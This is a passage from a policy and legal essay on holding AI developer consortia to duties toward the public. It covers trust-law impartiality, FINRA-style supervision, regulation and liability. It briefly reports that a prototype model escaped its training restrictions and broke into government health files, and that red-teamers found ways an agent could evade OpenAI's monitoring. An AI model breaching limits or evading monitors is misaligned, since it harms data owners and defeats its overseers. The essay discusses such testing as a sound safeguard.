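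A recent incident shows why a duty of candour needs reporting deadlines. In June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model got round its restrictions during training and broke into private files on an Australian government health website. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it sent a message to a generic email inbox that staff check once a day. The government called the disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the government now plans a law requiring frontier companies to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models.

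A consortium that owed the public candour could, without waiting for such a law, keep a list of officials to contact in each country and require members to warn them within days. Developers may fear that a government will use a frank report against them. The official review of the Australian incident recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, but Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement of the new law does not address limits on how the government may use the information. Without some protection, companies could meet the deadline while disclosing as little as possible.

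### Revising the threshold and warning people

A safe threshold can become unsafe even if nobody changes it. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a model that can write programs but poses no biological risk until better biological design tools appear. The consortium would therefore need to review the threshold on a regular schedule, and sooner after an incident or an important discovery. The pool institute's case, *Meneely*, shows the legal danger of commissioning research and then keeping the old standard. Nguyen and colleagues would write the obligation to revise into the body's charter and admit from the start that its early evaluations are provisional.

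Reviews should allow the threshold to be raised or lowered. If a new safeguard made models scoring 45 harmless, keeping a limit of 30 would needlessly deprive patients of useful models. But the members normally profit from a higher threshold, so an increase should wait until outsiders have reviewed the evidence. A reduction could take effect immediately, with a review soon afterwards in case two members were trying to shut out the third.

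A lower threshold stops only future releases. If an older model runs only on a developer's own computers, the developer can restrict its answers or withdraw it. If other people have downloaded the model, the members can do little except warn hospitals, health agencies and companies that sell artificial DNA. The warning would have to give these organizations enough detail to act on, but not so much that it shows an attacker what to try.

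The members might also decide to close the consortium. Miller writes that a fiduciary can ordinarily resign, but may be liable if she leaves without arranging a proper succession or resigns to profit from an opportunity. By analogy, the consortium could close only after giving notice and offering its test to somebody able to run it, and it could not close in October merely because all three members had launches in November.

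### Being fair to people who want different things

Revising a threshold will usually help some non-members and disappoint others. *Stakeholder Impartiality* (Licht, 2019) explains how trust law deals with a similar conflict. A man leaves money in trust for his widow and young children. The widow needs a safe income for medical expenses, while the children would gain more from risky investments that may grow over decades. Every choice of investments favours somebody, so the usual rule against serving people with conflicting interests would stop the trustee from acting at all, which would help none of them.

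The duty of impartiality instead lets a trustee act, provided she considers each group. English judges once thought it required equal treatment but had abandoned that view by the early twentieth century. In *Nestle v. National Westminster Bank*, Mr Justice Hoffmann rejected even the traditional image of holding the scales equally, partly because a trustee has to predict the future rather than weigh known quantities. He thought it would be inhuman to forbid a trustee to favour a widow who had fallen on hard times over a young and prosperous heir.

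The discretion is wide but has limits. In *Mulligan*, a New Zealand court held trustees liable for indulging a widow's wishes and buying only investments that paid high interest and could not grow in value. The example consortium would make a similar mistake if it listened only to the hospitals that buy its members' models. If it also took the retired teacher's fears seriously, it could still choose 50. It could also give extra weight to people in greater danger, such as those whose local hospitals could not cope with an epidemic. In *Siskind v. Sperry Retirement Program*, an American court accepted a pension plan that offered better benefits to workers whose jobs were more likely to disappear.

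Licht wants company directors to owe this duty to employees, customers and others whom their decisions affect. He calls it a light duty and thinks its main advantage is that it is workable. It may be too light for a consortium, because courts rarely find that a trustee has breached it. The three developers could write a sympathetic paragraph about each group and then choose 50 as they had always intended. That would be harder if they also had to publish an estimate of how each possible threshold would affect each group.

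The consortium could reasonably consider the complaint of the translator who expects to lose her work without changing the threshold, because a test for biological weapons is a poor way to protect jobs. But Nguyen and colleagues argue that the public will not trust a body that studies only the dangers companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They want protected funding for assessments of how models affect people's rights. Those assessments might lead to a separate standard or a recommendation that legislators deal with the problem.

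### Who counts as the public?

Whether the developers count people outside the United States can change the vote. In the worked example, 30 brings an expected gain of $1 billion and costs the members $600 million. Suppose half the harm from an epidemic would happen outside the United States. If the three developers count only Americans, the expected gain falls to $500 million, which is less than the cost, so someone who otherwise weighs everybody equally will reject 30.

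Leaving foreigners out of a decision that exposes them to the same pathogen is hard to justify. The signatories of the White House accord even say they are making the future safe for everyone. Nguyen and colleagues would give seats to allied governments, mainly because other countries are unlikely to respect certificates from a body that excludes them. That is a good reason to include Japan or South Korea, but a weaker one to include a poor country that buys few American models, even though it could suffer badly in an epidemic. Although a panel cannot seat every country, its staff can count deaths worldwide when they compare thresholds.

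Competitors are also non-members, so their losses would count under exclusive loyalty. If the threshold cost a small developer outside the consortium $50 million and the members $600 million, only the developer's loss would count. A member could then have its own losses counted by leaving. It makes more sense to treat lost profits alike, whoever suffers them. A competitor could still demand that nobody design the threshold to exclude it, and its employees would have the same claim to safety as anyone else.

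Future people are harder to include because they cannot comment on a draft, but trust law recognises them. Licht quotes *Cowan v. Scargill*, in which an English judge held that trustees must act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries. If the yearly risks in the example stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 26 per cent with a threshold of 50 and just under 10 per cent with a threshold of 30. Some of the people at risk in the tenth year would not have been born when the panel voted.

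Future people have an interest in avoiding mistakes that nobody can reverse. The panel can raise a threshold of 30 after six months, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Delay can also do permanent harm, because patients can die waiting for a treatment. This argument for caution is strongest for models that could spread beyond their developer's control, and the panel could require a larger majority before anyone releases one.

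## Who could hold a consortium to such a duty?

A panel can adopt good rules on conflicts of interest, published reasons and future people, and then ignore them. Suppose the example consortium has adopted all of these rules, but when its staff report that 30 is the safer threshold, the panel votes for 50 and publishes two vague sentences of explanation. To correct this, someone would have to learn what the staff had found, have a right to complain about the decision, and have the power to change it. Most possible enforcers meet only one or two of these conditions.

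### Victims, members and attorneys general

Injured people have the strongest reason to complain, and some American courts have let them sue careless standard-setters. But they can sue only after the injury, and until then the retired teacher cannot tell that the threshold is too high.

The members know much more. Any of the three developers could tell reporters about the vote or leave in protest, but they have little reason to when the lax threshold benefits all of them. Their employees may be more willing to speak. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large developers from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the public, but it might not cover the staff of a separate non-profit consortium.

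A state attorney general can act for the public as a whole without waiting for a victim to sue. The history of the tobacco industry shows that this power can achieve a lot, but slowly. In January 1954 American cigarette companies published an advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, that accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". Few industry groups have come closer to promising loyalty to the public. The companies also founded a joint research committee, which helped them cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

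Minnesota sued in 1994 and argued, among other things, that the companies had taken on a special duty by making such promises. The case settled in May 1998 before the jury reached a verdict, so it did not establish whether the argument was sound. Later that year the companies settled with 46 other states and agreed to shut down their joint research and lobbying bodies. The attorneys general succeeded only 44 years after the advertisement, and they relied on internal documents that the companies had fought to keep secret. An attorney general investigating the vote for 50 would need similar documents, and experts who could understand them.

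### Assessors inside the companies

Independent auditors can find a fault before anyone is hurt. Under the White House accord, each company is to have one, and in late 2026 two developers went further by letting outside researchers work inside their companies. In "An update on independent evaluators", Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

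In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access has already exposed weaknesses. "Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems" (METR, October 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained using rewards. It now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models.

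The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a government agency that can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. A company's power to redact or delay a report also matters, even if the company uses it honestly, because readers cannot easily tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or something embarrassing, and a report delayed by two months may come out after the launch. An assessor inside one developer would also see only part of a decision that three developers made together.

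### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Hassabis's proposal, can publish its findings, fine or expel brokerage firms, and order them to repay customers.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) gets its authority from Congress, which passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, after the 1929 stock market crash, and later amended it to let brokers form associations that regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. Hammond's *Double Deference in Administrative Law* reports that FINRA imposed $95.1 million in fines in 2015 and oversaw nearly 4,000 firms and about 640,000 brokers in 2016.

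FINRA committees and staff draft a new rule, the board approves it, and outsiders can usually comment before FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC then publishes the proposal and invites another round of comments. It normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or begin proceedings to decide whether to reject it, though it can extend this period. If it misses the deadline, the rule takes effect. The SEC can also delete or rewrite an existing FINRA rule, but seldom does.

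Discipline works similarly. A FINRA panel hears the case, and either side can appeal to a higher FINRA council. The accused firm can then take the case to the SEC, which considers it afresh, and then to a federal appeals court. FINRA itself cannot go to court if the SEC reduces a penalty. Hammond worries that this will push penalties down over time, because only mistakes that hurt the firm can reach a judge.

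A similar body for AI would have to file the threshold of 50 with a federal agency. The retired teacher could submit a comment, and the agency could ask why the staff had preferred 30 and set that number itself, all without her having to prove that anyone was disloyal.

### Who sits on FINRA's board

People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on FINRA's board because of an SEC enforcement action, not because brokers volunteered the change. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to deal with traders who were coordinating the prices they quoted, at investors' expense.

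The public majority on FINRA's board may not last. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. If the SEC agrees, the AI companies will be copying a model that has just dropped one of its main protections for the public. The title "public governor" also does not guarantee much distance from the industry, since Hammond noticed in 2016 that some of FINRA's public governors seemed to have very close industry ties.

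Critics have long accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of these complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly said that FINRA serves brokerages better than investors. Brad Bennett, who used to run its enforcement department, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one every few years than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it applied the label to none, though SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 firms deserved it.

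SLCG advises law firms on securities litigation, so it has some interest in finding misconduct. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he had inside knowledge of the penalties. It also applies to AI, because a developer could treat a small fine for breaking the threshold as a cost of doing business.

### Why suing FINRA is so hard

Courts treat FINRA as private for some purposes and as part of the government for others, often to FINRA's advantage. Hammond describes a case in which a woman claimed that NASD had violated her constitutional rights by questioning her under oath. The judge held that the Constitution did not bind NASD because it was a private body, but also that she could not claim damages because NASD had been doing the government's work.

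A federal appeals court later said "there is no question" that such bodies have absolute immunity from private damages suits over their regulatory work, according to InvestmentNews' *Appeals court tosses long-running suit against Finra*. The immunity has limits. An Eleventh Circuit opinion describes a trial judge who refused to apply it to NASD and its Nasdaq stock market because the complaint concerned their private commercial conduct. But choosing a safety threshold would almost certainly count as regulatory work.

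Giving up the right to sue an AI standards body in exchange for federal supervision might be reasonable if the supervisor examined every threshold carefully, but it would be a poor exchange if the supervisor approved whatever the body proposed.

### Deferring twice

Hammond argues that supervisors of this kind usually do approve what the industry proposes. Between 2009 and 2011, according to a report from Congress's auditors that she cites, the SEC rejected one FINRA rule. It almost never reviewed matters such as executive pay or how openly FINRA governed itself. (A low rejection rate is not conclusive, because the SEC negotiates changes before it decides. But outsiders do not take part in those negotiations.)

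A challenger can take the SEC's decision to court, but Hammond finds a second layer of deference there and calls the result "double deference". Judges generally defer to agencies because agencies know more about the subject and answer, at least indirectly, to elected politicians. Those reasons are much weaker when the agency has itself deferred to an industry body, because the expertise then belongs largely to the industry, which nobody elected.

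One of her examples is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body that writes reliability standards for the power grid under a federal agency's supervision. The agency may approve NERC's standards or send them back, but cannot write its own. The agency worried that NERC's definition of the grid left gaps, so it told NERC to adopt a stricter one or show in detail that another solution would work at least as well. NERC complained but produced a new definition, most of which the agency accepted. When New York State challenged the result, the court focused on the years of work and hundreds of pages behind it and examined little of the technical substance.

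This history is less discouraging than the name "double deference" suggests, because the supervisor pushed back and the standard seems to have improved. But the court's approach would reward an AI body for writing a very long report on why 50 was safe, even if its key argument was bad.

In 2024, after Hammond wrote, the US Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute (Mondaq, *SEC Administrative Courts Survive Industry Ban Challenge*). That removes part of the second layer, but probably not the part that matters most here. Whether a score of 45 is dangerous depends on evidence about models and pathogens, and judges still tend to defer on such technical questions.

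Hammond proposes that courts examine the industry body's records as well as the agency's. FINRA, for example, would have to document who took part in drafting a rule and how it answered serious objections. In an AI case, the judge would see the staff's report, and the agency would have to explain why it accepted 50 anyway.

### Constitutional challenges

Brokers make the opposite complaint about FINRA, that it has too much power over them. Under American constitutional law, a private body can help make binding rules only if a government agency supervises it. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a scheme that let coal producers propose minimum prices, on the grounds that a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Hammond complains that courts ask only whether an agency has this formal power, not whether the agency uses it.

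Recent cases have begun to test that approach. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The Supreme Court declined Alpine's request to hear the wider case, according to the docket for *Alpine Securities Corporation, Petitioner v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, et al* (2025).

FINRA barred Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage firm, and ordered him to repay $130,000 to investors he had defrauded. Smith argued that a private body could not discipline him because he had never registered with it. He lost in June 2026 because the statute also covers people who control a member firm (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). But a majority of the judges added that he "may well have been entitled" to a jury trial if he had asked for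 one earlier. The court refused to rehear the case in July (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026) describes an October request for the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines through its own hearings.

The non-profit New Civil Liberties Alliance supports another broker, Frank Black, whose case over sanctions of more than $70,000 took ten years to reach a court. In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), the group argues that FINRA must either obey the Constitution as the government does or accept much closer supervision by the SEC. Closer supervision would serve non-members of an AI consortium better than a right to a jury trial, which would let a developer keep selling a model that scored 55 while its lawyers prepared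 for trial. Congress could avoid some of this delay by letting a federal agency, rather than the private body, order a developer to stop.

### When the supervisor steps back

The law professor Steven Schwarcz distinguishes limited delegation, in which a private body proposes rules that the government must approve, from full delegation, in which the private body can also put its rules into effect. Duke Law's *Private ordering* (2026), a summary of his forthcoming paper, gives FINRA as an example of limited delegation. His example of full delegation is the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the rules for American companies' accounts. The SEC supervises less in accounting, where it has legal authority over the rules but in practice has left them to FASB.

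FASB has seven full-time members, most of whom are accountants or have prepared companies' accounts. Schwarcz argues that they attend more to their profession's interests than to investors'. Investors have waited decades for some of the changes they want. He also says loopholes in the rules helped Enron and Lehman Brothers hide billions of dollars in liabilities before they collapsed. FASB did not close the loophole Enron had used until after the company went bankrupt.

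Schwarcz's examples do not fully establish his conclusion. Enron exploited loopholes in accounting rules, but it also broke the rules, as it admitted when it corrected its accounts in November 2001. Government rules can have loopholes too. His evidence that investors' requests were neglected is stronger. Such neglect is to be expected when the people who must follow a standard hold most of the votes on it.

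He wants investors to have more seats and the SEC to approve accounting standards before they take effect. He also considers requiring companies to depart from a rule when following it would mislead people. An AI consortium could likewise require a developer to hold back a model it knew was dangerous, even if the model passed the consortium's test with a score of 49.

The planned Standards Authority would be further from government than FASB, because the SEC could take back FASB's power over accounting. Stan reports that the three founders based their plan on FINRA, but the main similarity so far is that the industry would run the Authority.

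| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | Federal statute | Agreement between developers |
| Who must follow its rules | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public | Undecided |
| Government approval of rules | Required for most rules | None |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None reported |
| Damages suits over its standards | Generally barred | Possible |

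Without a supervisor, the Standards Authority would have no outside agency to investigate it and demand public seats, as the SEC did with NASD in 1996. The authority would also have trouble controlling its members. A brokerage firm that leaves FINRA generally has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a developer that left the authority could keep selling its models. The founders might therefore avoid any rule strict enough to make a member leave.

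The public would keep the right to sue, which is some compensation. The authority's rules also would not bind rivals unless governments or customers insisted on them. But a well-known regulator's name may reassure people who do not realise that its supervisor is missing, and legislators may feel less urgency about creating one.

A supervisor would help only if it understood the subject. According to Kahn, the White House was considering in July 2026 whether to put an AI standards body under the SEC. The SEC has long supervised industry bodies but has little reason to employ people who understand pathogens. At first it would probably defer to an AI body even more than it does to FINRA.

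### When a government adopts a private standard

Governments can also take control of a standard without supervising the organisation that wrote it. When an American agency copies a private standard into its regulations, the agency, not the private body, has the power to enforce it.

The EU Court of Justice went further in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016). An Irish builder had used crushed stone from Irish Asphalt under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. One issue in the lawsuit was the effect of a European standard for such stone. CEN, a private body, had written the standard, so it was unclear whether an EU court had authority to interpret it.

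The court ruled that it did, because the standard had become part of EU law. The European Commission had requested the standard, monitored the work and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the reference was published, following the standard gave a company the same kind of legal presumption that the AI Act provides. But this presumption did not decide the contract dispute, so an Irish judge could still find that the stone was not of the quality the builder had paid for.

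In 2024 the same court ruled that two non-profits were entitled to free access to several European standards, mostly on toy safety, that CEN's members had been selling. It reasoned that the public has an interest in knowing the law.

If the Commission publishes references to the European AI standards now in preparation, those standards should have the same status. A national judge unsure what a standard required could ask the EU court, and anyone could read the standard for free. The example consortium's threshold would gain this status only if the Commission requested a standard from a recognised organisation and that organisation adopted the number through its own procedure, even if every developer already used it. The three developers could not then change it by agreeing among themselves.

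Adopting a consortium's standard does not make anyone a fiduciary, but it lets courts and officials control the standard. The public then has less need of the consortium's loyalty, provided officials examine the evidence before they adopt the number it sets.

### A regulator instead

If a consortium needs this much supervision, a government might do better to regulate developers directly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers direct regulation, although his company is helping to plan the Standards Authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he wants a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews, while Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies.

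Australia is planning a regulator of its own. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that every frontier AI company operating there would have to do the following, as Piper Alderman explains:

- keep its models secure during development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- report incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

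A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The duties would apply to each company whether or not it belonged to a consortium, so a company could not escape them by leaving one or by voting with competitors to relax a threshold. The government would have to show only that the company had broken a rule, not that it had been disloyal.

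Much of the plan is still undecided. The announcement does not define a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, and gives no starting date. The regulator might have limited influence over companies based in America, which could withhold a model from Australia and sell it elsewhere. People in Australia would still be exposed to a pathogen that someone made with that model abroad.

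Defenders of industry bodies reply that governments are too slow. The federal rule on grain elevators took almost ten years, and an AI rule that took as long would be useless. But much of that delay came from writing detailed requirements. Legislators can pass the duty once and let a regulator revise the tests, which is roughly what Australia's last requirement would allow. Governments can also act quickly when they are frightened. Axios reports that Washington intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay new models, first from Anthropic and then from OpenAI. Those interventions were improvised, so they are better evidence of the need to prepare an agency than of the government's readiness.

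Lack of expertise is the more serious difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the people who can properly test frontier models work increasingly in the private sector. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also had trouble keeping a leader. Kahn reports that its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. The administration had already replaced its original choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A government will struggle to find anyone who understands the models unless it hires people with industry experience, and then it has to manage their conflicts of interest.

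However, a regulator needs only enough skill to recognise a bad test, which doesn't require matching a developer's entire staff. It also needs the legal power to see the evidence and refuse a release. Two researchers were enough to find the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. A regulator could hire assessors like them and order a company to fix what they find.

Direct regulation would not remove the industry's influence either. Axios reports that critics fear large developers will use their lawyers and government contacts to shape the rules. But a public agency usually has to answer to courts and legislators, while a consortium answers to its members.

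### Making developers pay

Under liability rules, no one would have to choose a threshold in advance. Developers could release what they liked but would have to pay for any harm they caused. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people and attorneys general sue over defective ones.

This could change the vote in the earlier example, in which members who bore only a tenth of the harm rejected a threshold of 30. If the law made them bear all of it, even selfish members would choose 30 without a judge having to ask about their motives, because spending $600 million would save them an expected $1 billion.

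But if courts could trace only half the epidemics to a particular model, the expected saving would fall to $500 million and the members would go back to 50. The same would happen if the developers could pay for only half of a $50 billion disaster before going bankrupt. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes compulsory insurance, and punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers would pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe happened. His proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first, and an engineered epidemic may not be preceded by any.

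Liability therefore works best for frequent, traceable harms, such as a model that deletes a company's files. For a rare catastrophe, a regulator that can stop a release is more useful, because a court award cannot undo deaths. The two can operate together, provided legislators do not make compliance with an industry standard a complete defence. If they did, the three developers could reduce their liability by voting to raise the threshold.
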